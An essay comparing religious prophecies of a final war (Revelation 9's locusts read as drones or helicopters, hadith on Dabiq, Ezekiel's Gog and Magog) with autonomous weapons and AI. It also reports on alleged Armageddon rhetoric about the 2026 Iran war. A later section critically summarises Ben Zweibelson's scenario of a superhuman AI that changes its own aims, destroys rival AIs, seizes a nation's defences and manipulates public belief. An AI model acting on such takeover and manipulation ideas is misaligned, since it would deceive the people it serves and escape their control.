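The Islamic texts are hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. IslamQA's *Will civilisation collapse at the end of time* quotes the main ones. In the best known, a Muslim army fights the Byzantines at al-A'maq or Dabiq in Syria. Its soldiers have hung their swords on olive trees and are dividing the spoils when they hear a false report that the Dajjal, the deceiver of the last days, has reached their families. In another, ten horsemen scout ahead, and Muhammad says he knows their names and the colours of their horses. In a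 third, Muslims burn the bows, arrows and shields of Gog and Magog as firewood for seven years.

### Machines John had no words for

The Christian argument that Revelation describes drones starts from the premise that if God showed John a modern battle, he could only have described the aircraft by comparing them to things he knew. In *Are Drones the Future of War?*, Zekic (2025) thinks that someone from the first century who saw a group of MQ-9 Reapers, which are large American armed drones, might well have described locusts with iron breastplates and scorpions' tails.

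Zekic, who writes for The Trumpet, the magazine of the Philadelphia Church of God, adds that today's drones may not be exactly what John saw. The magazine's editor, Gerald Flurry, asked in 2024 whether the locusts could be swarms of aircraft that coordinate their flight through AI. Flurry expects Germany to lead the power that uses them and mentions the German air force's experiments with swarms. The magazine was more cautious in 2021, when news spread of the UN report on drones in Libya. Its article *Here's What You Need in a World of Killer Robots* interpreted the locusts as modern killing machines but said that none of John's comparisons "seem to specify the use of unmanned drones".

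In the United Church of God's *Coming, The Great A.I. "Terminator" War?* (2025), Jim Tuck, a pastor in the church, asked whether the locusts might be drones, whether their stings might be missiles or lasers, and whether torment without death might mean chemical weapons. The title refers to the 1984 film in which intelligent machines try to exterminate humanity. Tuck thinks AI with control of nuclear weapons might bring the world close to that, but he does not claim that the Bible foretells a revolt by machines.

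A few months later, *Manifested Artificial Intelligence is Coming* (Tuck, 2026) acknowledged that the words "robot" and "AI" do not appear in scripture. It argued only that modern technology will probably make war as deadly as Jesus warned in the Gospel of Matthew. This claim is easier to defend, but any sufficiently destructive weapon, including the hydrogen bomb, would fit it.

In *Rise of the Drones*, Britt Gillette, who writes about prophecy, makes a different argument. He reads Revelation as predicting a war of global conquest that humanity survives. He argues that nobody could win such a war today because nuclear powers can destroy one another, so he expects new technology, including swarms and AI, to make nuclear deterrence obsolete. He suggests that these technologies may be the "great sword" of Revelation 6, then adds, "Perhaps not." The argument is coherent for someone who accepts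 his reading of the prophecy, but its last step is a military forecast, and the difficulty of finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher counts against that forecast for now.

Gillette does not identify the locusts with drones in that article. The association probably comes from pieces such as Prophecy Update's *Did Revelation 9 Predict The Rise Of Drone Swarm Technology?* (2026), which puts his description of swarms beside the locust passage and also mentions a US Navy swarm programme with the acronym LOCUST. The navy presumably chose that name because swarms resemble locusts, so it is not evidence that the passage predicted drones.

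### From cannon to helicopters to drones

An earlier generation of readers thought the locusts in Revelation 9 were helicopters. The American writer Hal Lindsey did the most to spread this idea. His first book, *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), had sold more than 18 million copies in English by 1993, according to *Hal Lindsey (b. 1930) The Father of Apocalyptic Christian Zionism* (Sizer, 2016). In *Cobra Helicopters and Malleable Literalism*, the Baptist pastor Doug Van Dorn quotes a 1973 book in which a friend of Lindsey's who had fought in Vietnam read the chapter and concluded that the locusts were Cobra attack helicopters.

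Lindsey at first said that his reading of John's vision as helicopters might be "conjecture", but by 1997 he was much surer. *The Cultural Adaptation of Apocalyptic Imagery* (Stancil, 1999) compares his books and finds that the later one claims John travelled through time and saw real helicopters. The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman explains how Lindsey matched the details of the vision to helicopters, and Tuck's questions about drones can be compared with those matches.

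| Detail in Revelation 9 | Lindsey and his friend on helicopters | Tuck's questions about drones |
|---|---|---|
| Gold crowns | Pilots' helmets | Part of the craft's appearance |
| Human faces | Pilots behind the windscreen | Part of the craft's appearance |
| Women's hair | Spinning rotor blades | No suggestion |
| Lions' teeth | Six-barrelled cannon | No suggestion |
| Sound of chariots | Rotor noise | The sound of a helicopter |
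| Stings in the tails | Nerve gas sprayed from the tail | Missiles or lasers |
| Torment without death | Nerve gas | Chemical weapons |

Drones fit some of the passage better than helicopters do. They can fly in the numbers that "locusts" implies. The locusts are also told whom to harm and for how long, much as a commander limits an autonomous weapon to a kind of target and a period of time, though human soldiers get such orders too. The locusts' human faces fit drones less well than helicopters, because a drone has no pilot on board. A commenter on Reading Acts' *The Fifth Trumpet* (2020) suggested that the face belongs to the person watching the drone's video. That would make it a remote-controlled drone, since nobody needs to watch an autonomous one.

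People were matching Revelation 9 to new weapons long before helicopters existed. According to *Matthew Henry's Commentary*, the seventeenth-century English scholar Joseph Mede thought the horsemen's fire, smoke and brimstone described the great guns that the Turks used against Constantinople. Mede took the locusts for Arab armies, while many other Protestants took them for monks and friars, according to a commentary on Bible Hub. An interpreter quoted in EGW Writings' *The Seven Trumpets Continued* thought the reference to Arabs and Turks could "scarcely be misunderstood".

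Interpretations of the colours of the horsemen's armour have also changed. Bible Study Tools' *Revelation 9* matches them to the scarlet, blue and yellow of Ottoman dress, whereas Lindsey interpreted them as Chinese flags on military vehicles. Tuck's church, the United Church of God, has also published a different interpretation of the locusts. In its *Futuristic Weapons and the Bible*, from the late 1990s, another of its ministers compared them to the non-lethal weapons the Pentagon was then developing.

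This history shows that John's description is loose enough to fit many noisy, armoured and frightening things, so its resemblance to drones is weak evidence that he saw drones. The drone reading could still be right even though earlier ones were wrong. How obvious a reading seems also depends on what people see around them. A former student of the University of California, Los Angeles, recalled in Christianity Today's *What Hal Lindsey Taught Me About the Second Coming* (1999) that police helicopters hovered near the campus every day in the late 1960s, when teaching about an imminent end "made a lot of sense".

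### Revelation in the Roman world

Historians usually read Revelation as a message to people John knew. Ehrman argues that authors write for readers of their own time and place, so a message to Christians in ancient Philadelphia, in what is now Turkey, was not meant for Philadelphia, Pennsylvania. This is a sound working rule for historians, but it won't persuade someone who thinks God was the real author and had later readers in mind.

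The Anglican scholar Ian Paul wrote *Is the war in Iran the start of Armageddon?* on Psephizo after reports in 2026 that a commander had linked the war to Revelation when addressing American troops. Paul points out that John addressed Revelation to seven named cities, listed in the order a traveller would reach them, and filled it with references to their world. He reads the beast of Revelation 13 as the Roman imperial power those cities already faced.

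Paul's best evidence is in Revelation 22, where an angel tells John not to seal up his vision, "because the time is near". In the Book of Daniel, by contrast, a heavenly messenger tells Daniel to seal up his vision "until the time of the end", because it concerns events long after his time.

Lindsey relied on the verse in Daniel to argue that God had encoded the prophecies so that people could fully understand them only when their fulfilment was close. That would explain why earlier readers saw cannon and monks in them. Paul's comparison is a serious problem for this defence, because John receives the opposite instruction. A believer who replied to Paul's article thought John's words were supposed to "transcend the centuries" and be hard to understand at first. Historical evidence can show what John's first readers would probably have understood, but it can't rule out that God also meant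 something that neither they nor John knew.

### Demons instead of machines

Many Christians who expect Revelation to come true in the future also reject the idea that its locusts are drones. John Walvoord, who ran the seminary where Lindsey studied and was among the best-known teachers of future fulfillment, takes the locusts in *The Fifth And Sixth Trumpets* as a picture of demons that will torment people shortly before Christ returns. The prophecy podcaster Todd Hampson told The Christian Post, in *Pentagon reportedly eyeing 'massive' drone program to strike 1,000 targets*, that the locusts are "some type of literal demonic locusts". Like Gillette, Hampson thinks drones may be part of what the sword in Revelation 6 represents.

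Reading Acts traces the features of Revelation's locusts to older writing. Exodus describes a plague of locusts in Egypt, and the prophet Joel uses locusts as an image of an invading army. Bible Gateway's *The Locusts and Their King* adds that Joel compares them to lions and galloping horses. Demons and fearsome angels have dishevelled hair like a woman's in early Jewish works such as the Testament of Solomon and the Apocalypse of Zephaniah. The parallels with Joel are the most reliable because Joel is certainly older than Revelation, while the Testament of Solomon may be later.

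If these parallels are right, John was using images his readers already knew, not struggling for words to describe what he saw, so there is less need for a machine to explain them. Lindsey could answer that the passage involves both demons and machines. In 1973 he described the locusts as possessed by demons from the pit, and he thought God might use modern devices to carry out his judgments. That lets him account for the pit and its angel, which are hard to explain if the locusts are only aircraft.

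### Whether such a reading could be proved wrong

Identifying the locusts of Revelation 9 with a specific weapon can contradict the text. Ehrman argues that the locusts are not attack helicopters because they are forbidden to kill anyone, whereas governments build attack helicopters to kill. The same objection applies to the drones now used in Ukraine. Tuck suggests chemical weapons to answer this objection, but it is difficult to see how any known chemical could torment people for five months without killing anyone.

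The general claim that John saw some modern weapon is much harder to refute. An interpreter can explain a detail that doesn't fit by saying that John struggled to describe what he saw, and a weapon that doesn't fit by saying that the right one may not exist yet. Van Dorn calls this a "non-falsifiable defense system". He cites the ten-horned beast of Revelation 13, which Lindsey identified in 1970 with what became the European Union. That explanation no longer appeared in Lindsey's books after the union grew past ten members. Lindsey also suggested that the events of the end could take place within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Stancil notes that he carefully hedged that forecast with words like "if" and "could".

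Nobody can disprove either the drone reading or the demonic reading in advance, but critics can already check the evidence for the demonic reading, such as Joel's use of locusts. The drone reading would be easier to test if its supporters named the weapon and the date beforehand and agreed to abandon the reading if they were wrong. Flurry's expectation that Germany will lead the attacking power makes his version somewhat easier to test, though he sets no date.

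### Whether swords mean swords

The hadith, by contrast, plainly name swords and horses, which modern armies hardly use. According to IslamQA, a Sunni website, most contemporary scholars who discuss the question take these references literally and conclude that today's technology must disappear before the last battles. One of them, Umar al-Ashqar, thought modern civilisation would most likely destroy itself.

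IslamQA also prefers the literal reading but does not claim that civilisation must collapse, because the texts don't mention a collapse. It points out that some fighters still use swords, horses and mules despite modern technology. It leaves the rest to God and sees little practical benefit in discussing the matter.

The other view is that Muhammad chose words his companions would understand. In *Will Modern Day Weapons Be Used with Weapons of Antiquity*, an answer on the Sunni website SeekersGuidance, Ilyas Patel observes that Muhammad's language had no word for a tank, a drone or a machine gun, so "sword" may stand for whatever weapons people have when the prophesied events happen. Patel offers this only as a possibility and tells the questioner to prepare for death with good deeds. IslamWeb's *Jesus' descent and the presence of technology* (2011) sets out both opinions and concludes that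 people will be able to interpret the texts only when the events happen.

Shia Muslims await the return of the Mahdi, a divinely guided leader. Amina Inloes, in *Will any wars after the reappearance of Imam Mehdi (as) be fought*, an answer on Al-Islam.org, would expect his wars to involve modern weapons and thinks "swords" could be a figure of speech. But she considers it entirely possible that a disaster such as a huge solar flare will have made modern technology unworkable by then. She finds "no clear evidence either way".

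This argument resembles the Christian one about John's vocabulary but requires less reinterpretation, because "sword" is a common figure of speech for weapons in general, whereas nobody used "locust" to mean an aircraft. Some details still favour the literal reading. The colours of the scouts' horses are hard to explain if the horses stand for vehicles, and the use of weapons as firewood does not fit tanks. But the literal reading also requires armies to have given up better weapons, either because of a collapse, which the hadith never describe, or for some other reason.

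If the swords in the hadith are literal, autonomous weapons will be absent from the battle at Dabiq or matter little in it. If the swords are figurative, they could stand for drones, rifles or something nobody has invented, so the hadith give no particular reason to expect autonomous weapons.

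## What decides the final war in religious writing

In the main Jewish, Christian and Islamic accounts of a last war, God decides the outcome. Weapons kill huge numbers of people in some of these accounts, but better weapons would not have saved the losing side.

### How the wars in scripture end

In Ezekiel 38 and 39, a ruler called Gog, from the land of Magog, leads an army of many nations against Israel, whose people live in towns without walls. No Israelite army fights him. God sends an earthquake, disease, hail and fire, and Gog's soldiers turn their swords on one another. God then strikes the bow from Gog's left hand and the arrows from his right. The Israelites burn the weapons as fuel for seven years and spend seven months burying the dead.

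Under the removal test, neither side's weapons were decisive. In Ezekiel, God acts alone so that the nations will know who he is. A strong Israelite army would have obscured his role. In the Book of Judges, God cuts Gideon's army from 32,000 men to 300 so that Israel can't claim to have saved itself.

In one modern interpretation, Gog has far better weapons and still loses. A book on the Israeli site Mendele cites the nineteenth-century commentator Malbim, who thought the arrows in Jeremiah 50 would find their targets as if they had minds of their own. The book interprets these arrows as guided missiles in the war of Gog and Magog, and reads a passage in Numbers as a promise that God will break them. Both readings are doubtful, because Jeremiah was describing an attack on Babylon, and in the translation of Numbers that the book quotes, God pierces his enemies with arrows rather than breaking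 theirs.

The War Scroll, one of the Dead Sea Scrolls, describes a final war between the Sons of Light and the Sons of Darkness in such detail that it gives the dimensions of their shields. Human fighting produces only a stalemate, with each side getting the upper hand three times. God then wins the seventh round for the Sons of Light.

In Revelation 19, the beast and the kings of the earth gather to fight Christ, who rides out on a white horse with the armies of heaven. The beast and a false prophet are thrown into a lake of fire, and Christ kills the rest with a sword that comes out of his mouth, which many interpreters take to mean his word. John doesn't describe a battle or say that the armies of heaven, who wear white linen, do any fighting.

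Matthew 24:22 comes closest to modern fears of annihilation. Jesus warns of suffering so great that nobody would survive it if God did not cut the days short for the sake of his chosen people. A war that killed everyone would have no winner, so it would not be decisive. Many scholars connect the passage with the Roman destruction of Jerusalem in the year 70, because Jesus has just told people in Judea to flee to the mountains. On that reading, the warning may cover only the people of Judea.

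In a United Church of God article, the pastor Jim Tuck asked whether Revelation's locusts might be drones and described a drone that finds people by their body heat, so that nobody can hide. He also wrote that Iran survived the twelve-day war of 2025 because neither Israel nor the United States meant to obliterate it. He probably overstates what their aircraft could have done without nuclear weapons, but he is right that the harm a war does depends partly on what the stronger side wants.

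Soldiers matter more in the hadith. In one, from the ninth-century collection of Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, human fighting decides a campaign between Muslims and Byzantines. They fight for three days without a result, and the Muslims win on the fourth, but families of a hundred find only one man left alive.

The Dajjal, the false messiah, appears after the Muslims' victory over the Byzantines. Jesus descends and kills him with a spear. But in the hadith about Dabiq, Muhammad says the Dajjal would dissolve like salt in water at the sight of Jesus, even if Jesus left him alone. So the spear also fails the removal test. It seems to serve mainly as proof of the killing, because Jesus shows the people the blood on it. In another hadith, Gog and Magog come next, and nobody is able to fight them. Jesus and his companions pray, and God kills the invaders with worms in their necks.

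### Rogue combatant or saviour

An Israeli article, apparently from Breaking Israel News, asked whether artificial intelligence would be a "rogue combatant" in the war of Gog and Magog or an unforeseen saviour. The site, now called Israel365 News, covers current events as signs of biblical prophecy. It has repeatedly turned to Michael Laitman for an answer. He founded Bnei Baruch, which teaches Kabbalah, or Jewish mysticism.

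Laitman wrote *Kabbalist Says Be Optimistic About AI-Powered Weapons Destroying Everything* (Breaking Israel News, 2018) after watching *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. He expected people to build such weapons "and even worse", but he hoped people would learn from this prospect that they need unity more than new technology.

Laitman compares the present with the Tower of Babel. In the Jewish retelling he quotes, the builders ignored a man who fell to his death but wept over a fallen brick. When they could no longer understand one another, they took up swords and half the world died. In Laitman's account, Abraham then taught some of the survivors to live together, and they became the Jewish people. Laitman believes that people can avoid another such slaughter by uniting in the same way, and that AI weapons would help only by frightening them into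 doing so.

Nuclear weapons have threatened cities since 1945. Fear of them has probably made the great powers more careful, but it hasn't united them.

Israel365 News' *IDF used autonomous AI drones in Gaza* (2021) connects Laitman's views to a particular weapon. In May 2021, Israeli forces used a drone swarm against Hamas, and the article presents this as the technology of Gog and Magog. Its evidence is weak. The article describes swarms as free of human control, but this swarm was not autonomous by the account of an Israeli military spokesperson it quotes, who said that one operator controlled all the drones, with a commander beside him for significant decisions.

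Laitman's quoted remarks don't mention Gaza or swarms either. At least one comes from his 2018 article about the film, and several others reappeared three months later in Israel365 News' *Fmr Google executive warns* (2021), which was about robot arms that learned to pick up a ball. He says that technology people developed for their own good can "immediately turn around and be used against man", which describes people misusing a weapon at least as well as a machine rebelling.

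Israel365 News' *Project December* reports on an attempt to imitate the dead with AI. It quotes Yosef Berger, the rabbi of King David's Tomb in Jerusalem, who says that the experiment is forbidden and has no chance of success, because the dead will rise only when God wills it. In Ezekiel, God brings a valley of dry bones back to life shortly before Gog attacks. Berger was not discussing war, but his reasoning would also rule out a machine as the saviour in Ezekiel's war.

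### A war fought through screens

Shalom Arush, a Hasidic rabbi in Israel, thinks the final war has already begun and that nobody will fight it with weapons. In *Gog and Magog Are Hiding in Your Smartphone Screen, Warns Rabbi* (Israel365 News, 2017), he says Gog and Magog are "the chatrooms, the texting, the screens and social media". He thinks these cut people off from God, and that the war can be won only by getting rid of screens and returning to faith, study and prayer. He expects few to listen. He says the Messiah will eventually conquer the world with his prayers, "without firing a single shot".

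The article adds that other Jewish scholars have understood the prophecy as a struggle within souls. It quotes Yair Amichai-Hamburger, a psychologist who studies the internet and agrees with Arush that phones harm families and prayer. His agreement supports the complaint about phones but isn't evidence that a prophesied war is under way. Unlike Arush, he thinks people can use the internet to repair the damage.

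### The Vatican and the golem

Some religious writers also discuss autonomous weapons without placing them in a final war. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI from January 2025, two Vatican departments treat them as a moral problem. They object that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgement and repeat Pope Francis's view that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. They also worry that such weapons make war easier to wage, when it should be a last resort. The note alludes to the talking image of the beast in Revelation 13, but in a warning against treating AI as an idol.

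Israel's Chief Rabbinate has discussed AI with the Vatican too. In *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (2026), a rabbi who took part recalls that he began with the legend of the golem of Prague, in which a sixteenth-century rabbi known as the Maharal makes a man of clay. In many versions, the golem protects the city's Jews until it turns violent and the Maharal has to stop it. The golem is much closer to a rogue combatant than anything in Ezekiel. The legend is also a warning to people who make powerful things, and that warning doesn't depend on when the world will end.

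### Zweibelson's "techno-eschatology"

Eschatology is religious teaching about the end of the age. The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, argues that armies need a technological version of it. He expects AI to become far more capable than any person within about a decade, and thinks it would end strategy as soldiers now understand it.

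He starts from the work of Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who described several philosophies of war in the 1960s. Western armies follow the one that comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, in which states go to war for political ends and will do so again. Clausewitz wrote that in war "the result is never final". In an eschatological philosophy, history leads to a last battle that ends all war. Rapoport applied this to Marxists who expected a final revolution as well as to religious believers.

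Zweibelson's argument has four main steps:

1. A nuclear weapon does only what people designed it to do, but a superhuman AI could change its own aims.
2. The first country to build one might gain an advantage that no collection of other weapons could deter.
3. The AI would not tolerate competition, so it would try to eliminate any rival AI before it became a threat.
4. It could beat a country without beating its army, by destroying the population's shared sense of what is real.

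He calls this last kind of conflict "phantasmal war", because the people who lose it may never realise it happened. In one of his scenarios, 80 per cent of Taiwan's citizens suddenly stop wanting to resist China. Most of those who still want to resist use computers and social media very little.

| Account | What settles the war | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ezekiel 38–39 | God destroys Gog's army | Israel lives in safety |
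| Matthew 24 | God cuts the days short | Some people survive |
| Revelation 19 | Christ kills the armies that oppose him | He reigns for a thousand years |
| Hadith | Jesus kills the Dajjal, and God kills Gog and Magog | Peace and plenty |
| Arush | Faith, and the Messiah's prayers | The Messiah rules the world |
| Zweibelson | A superhuman AI | Paradise, captivity or extinction |

Zweibelson's account closely resembles the religious ones. He also expects a final war in which a power beyond human understanding decides the outcome and soldiers make little difference. In his account, AI starts out as a weapon like Gog's and ends up taking God's place. But believers know who will win and trust the winner, whereas Zweibelson's AI might turn on its builders.

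He also thinks governments can still change the outcome. He wants tighter export controls, better secrecy and a lead of one or two years over China, so that American developers have time to be careful. This doesn't fit well with Rapoport's idea that nobody can avoid the final battle. Zweibelson's forecast is closer to an ordinary warning about an arms race, with unusually high stakes.

He expects some readers to reply that AI will soon stop improving. That reply looks weaker now than when he wrote, given how fast AI has advanced in 2026. A better objection is that he assumes too quickly that intelligence brings power. An AI that designed a perfect drone would still need motors, batteries and factories to build it, and its enemy might have nuclear weapons. Even in one of his own scenarios, a Russia that has fallen far behind in AI wipes out the world's satellites with four nuclear explosions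 in space.

The assumption that two such systems would have to fight is also questionable. In Fearon's model of bargaining, states are more likely to fight when they disagree about who would win. Two superhuman AIs might estimate each other's strength well enough to make a deal, though neither could be sure that the other would keep it. The idea of phantasmal war is hard to test, because if the losers can't notice their defeat, ordinary life is as much evidence for that defeat as against it. Zweibelson could make testing easier by predicting how far AI will be able to shift public opinion by a given date.

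His opening story also undermines the claim that superhuman AI would settle everything. In May 2030 an American AI takes control of the country's defences, and a Chinese one responds within twelve hours. They destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century. Neither country is sure who won, so the AIs were not decisive for either one, even though they would be the most destructive weapons in history.

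### Whether belief in a final war changes conduct

Zweibelson warns that a country about to lose the race for superhuman AI might launch a nuclear attack to stop the winner. Believing that the race was final would be enough. Religious belief in a last war raises a similar worry. The former Israeli foreign minister Shlomo Ben-Ami (2024) wrote that some Israelis saw the Hamas attack of October 2023 as the start of the war of Gog and Magog. He feared escalation because Hamas and some American evangelicals also hoped for a redemptive war. Religious leaders in Salon's *The ancient prophecy behind the Iran war is a modern invention* (2026) warned that such beliefs might outweigh the taboo on using nuclear weapons. A leader who expects destruction to bring salvation might be harder to deter.

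Such beliefs have sometimes led to violence. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader preached a coming Armageddon, made nerve gas and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Other believers have been more flexible. The Islamic State seized Dabiq in 2014 and named a magazine after it because of the hadith about the battle there. When Syrian rebels with Turkish support advanced on the town in 2016, the group's fighters left after little resistance, and the group said in its newspaper that the great battle would come later. Ronald Reagan talked about Armageddon more than most American presidents, but he signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a class of nuclear missiles.

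The newest evidence comes from American troops in the 2026 war with Iran, and it is hard to assess. Three days after the war began, Larsen (2026), in *U.S. Troops Were Told Iran War Is for “Armageddon,” Return of Jesus*, reported a non-commissioned officer's complaint to the Military Religious Freedom Foundation (MRFF), a watchdog group. The officer said a commander had told a briefing that Jesus had chosen Trump "to light the signal fire in Iran to cause Armageddon". The MRFF told Larsen it had received more than 110 similar complaints from over 40 units. A later count, which Media Matters repeated, was above 200.

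Many outlets carried the story but had little evidence of their own. Military.com's *Commanders Accused of Framing Iran War as Biblical Mandate, Jesus' 'Return'* (2026) credited Larsen for the quotation. Pidcock's *Are US military commanders really talking about Armageddon?* relays the doubts of Hemant Mehta, an atheist writer one might expect to welcome the story. Mehta asked why so many soldiers had called one organisation and apparently no reporters. In *What We Know About 'Jesus', 'Signal Fire', 'Armageddon' Alleged Quote* (2026), the fact-checker Ed Payne traced the quotation to a single anonymous source. The MRFF cited confidentiality and would not give him the original email, but its president offered to put his site in touch with clients.

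The Freedom From Religion Foundation, which does similar work to the Military Religious Freedom Foundation (MRFF) and is much larger, had promoted the claims. When The Debrief asked about them, the larger group's lawyer said it would be surprising if the MRFF had made the complaint up, but that his group had not been able to verify the complaints and had received none directly from service members.

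Soldiers have good reason to stay anonymous when they accuse a commander, so the lack of named witnesses doesn't show that the briefing never happened. Several people may have complained about the same briefing, so the total number of complaints doesn't show how many briefings there were. According to the Military Religious Freedom Foundation's *MRFF Clients Featured by MS NOW* (2026), at least one of the group's clients had spoken to a broadcaster by October. That soldier complained of pressure to wage "a holy war" against Iran, which supports the broader claim of religious pressure but not the quotation about Armageddon.

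Defence secretary Pete Hegseth's own words are better evidence of how the Pentagon's leadership talks about war. The Military Religious Freedom Foundation's *MRFF Vehemently Denounces Pious Petey’s Establishment of an Office* (2026) quotes a USA Today report in which he said that "while we wage physical war, we all know the real battle is spiritual". Arush might agree, but he would respond by getting rid of the screens and praying, while Hegseth runs the world's most expensive armed forces. Hegseth did not say there that the war would bring about the end of the age.

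Even if all the complaints are accurate, they show only what commanders told their troops. In the complaint that began the story, the commander urged troops not to be afraid. Soldiers who believe God has planned a war may well fight harder in it, but nobody has produced evidence that such a belief changed a target, a choice of weapon or the decision to accept a ceasefire in April.
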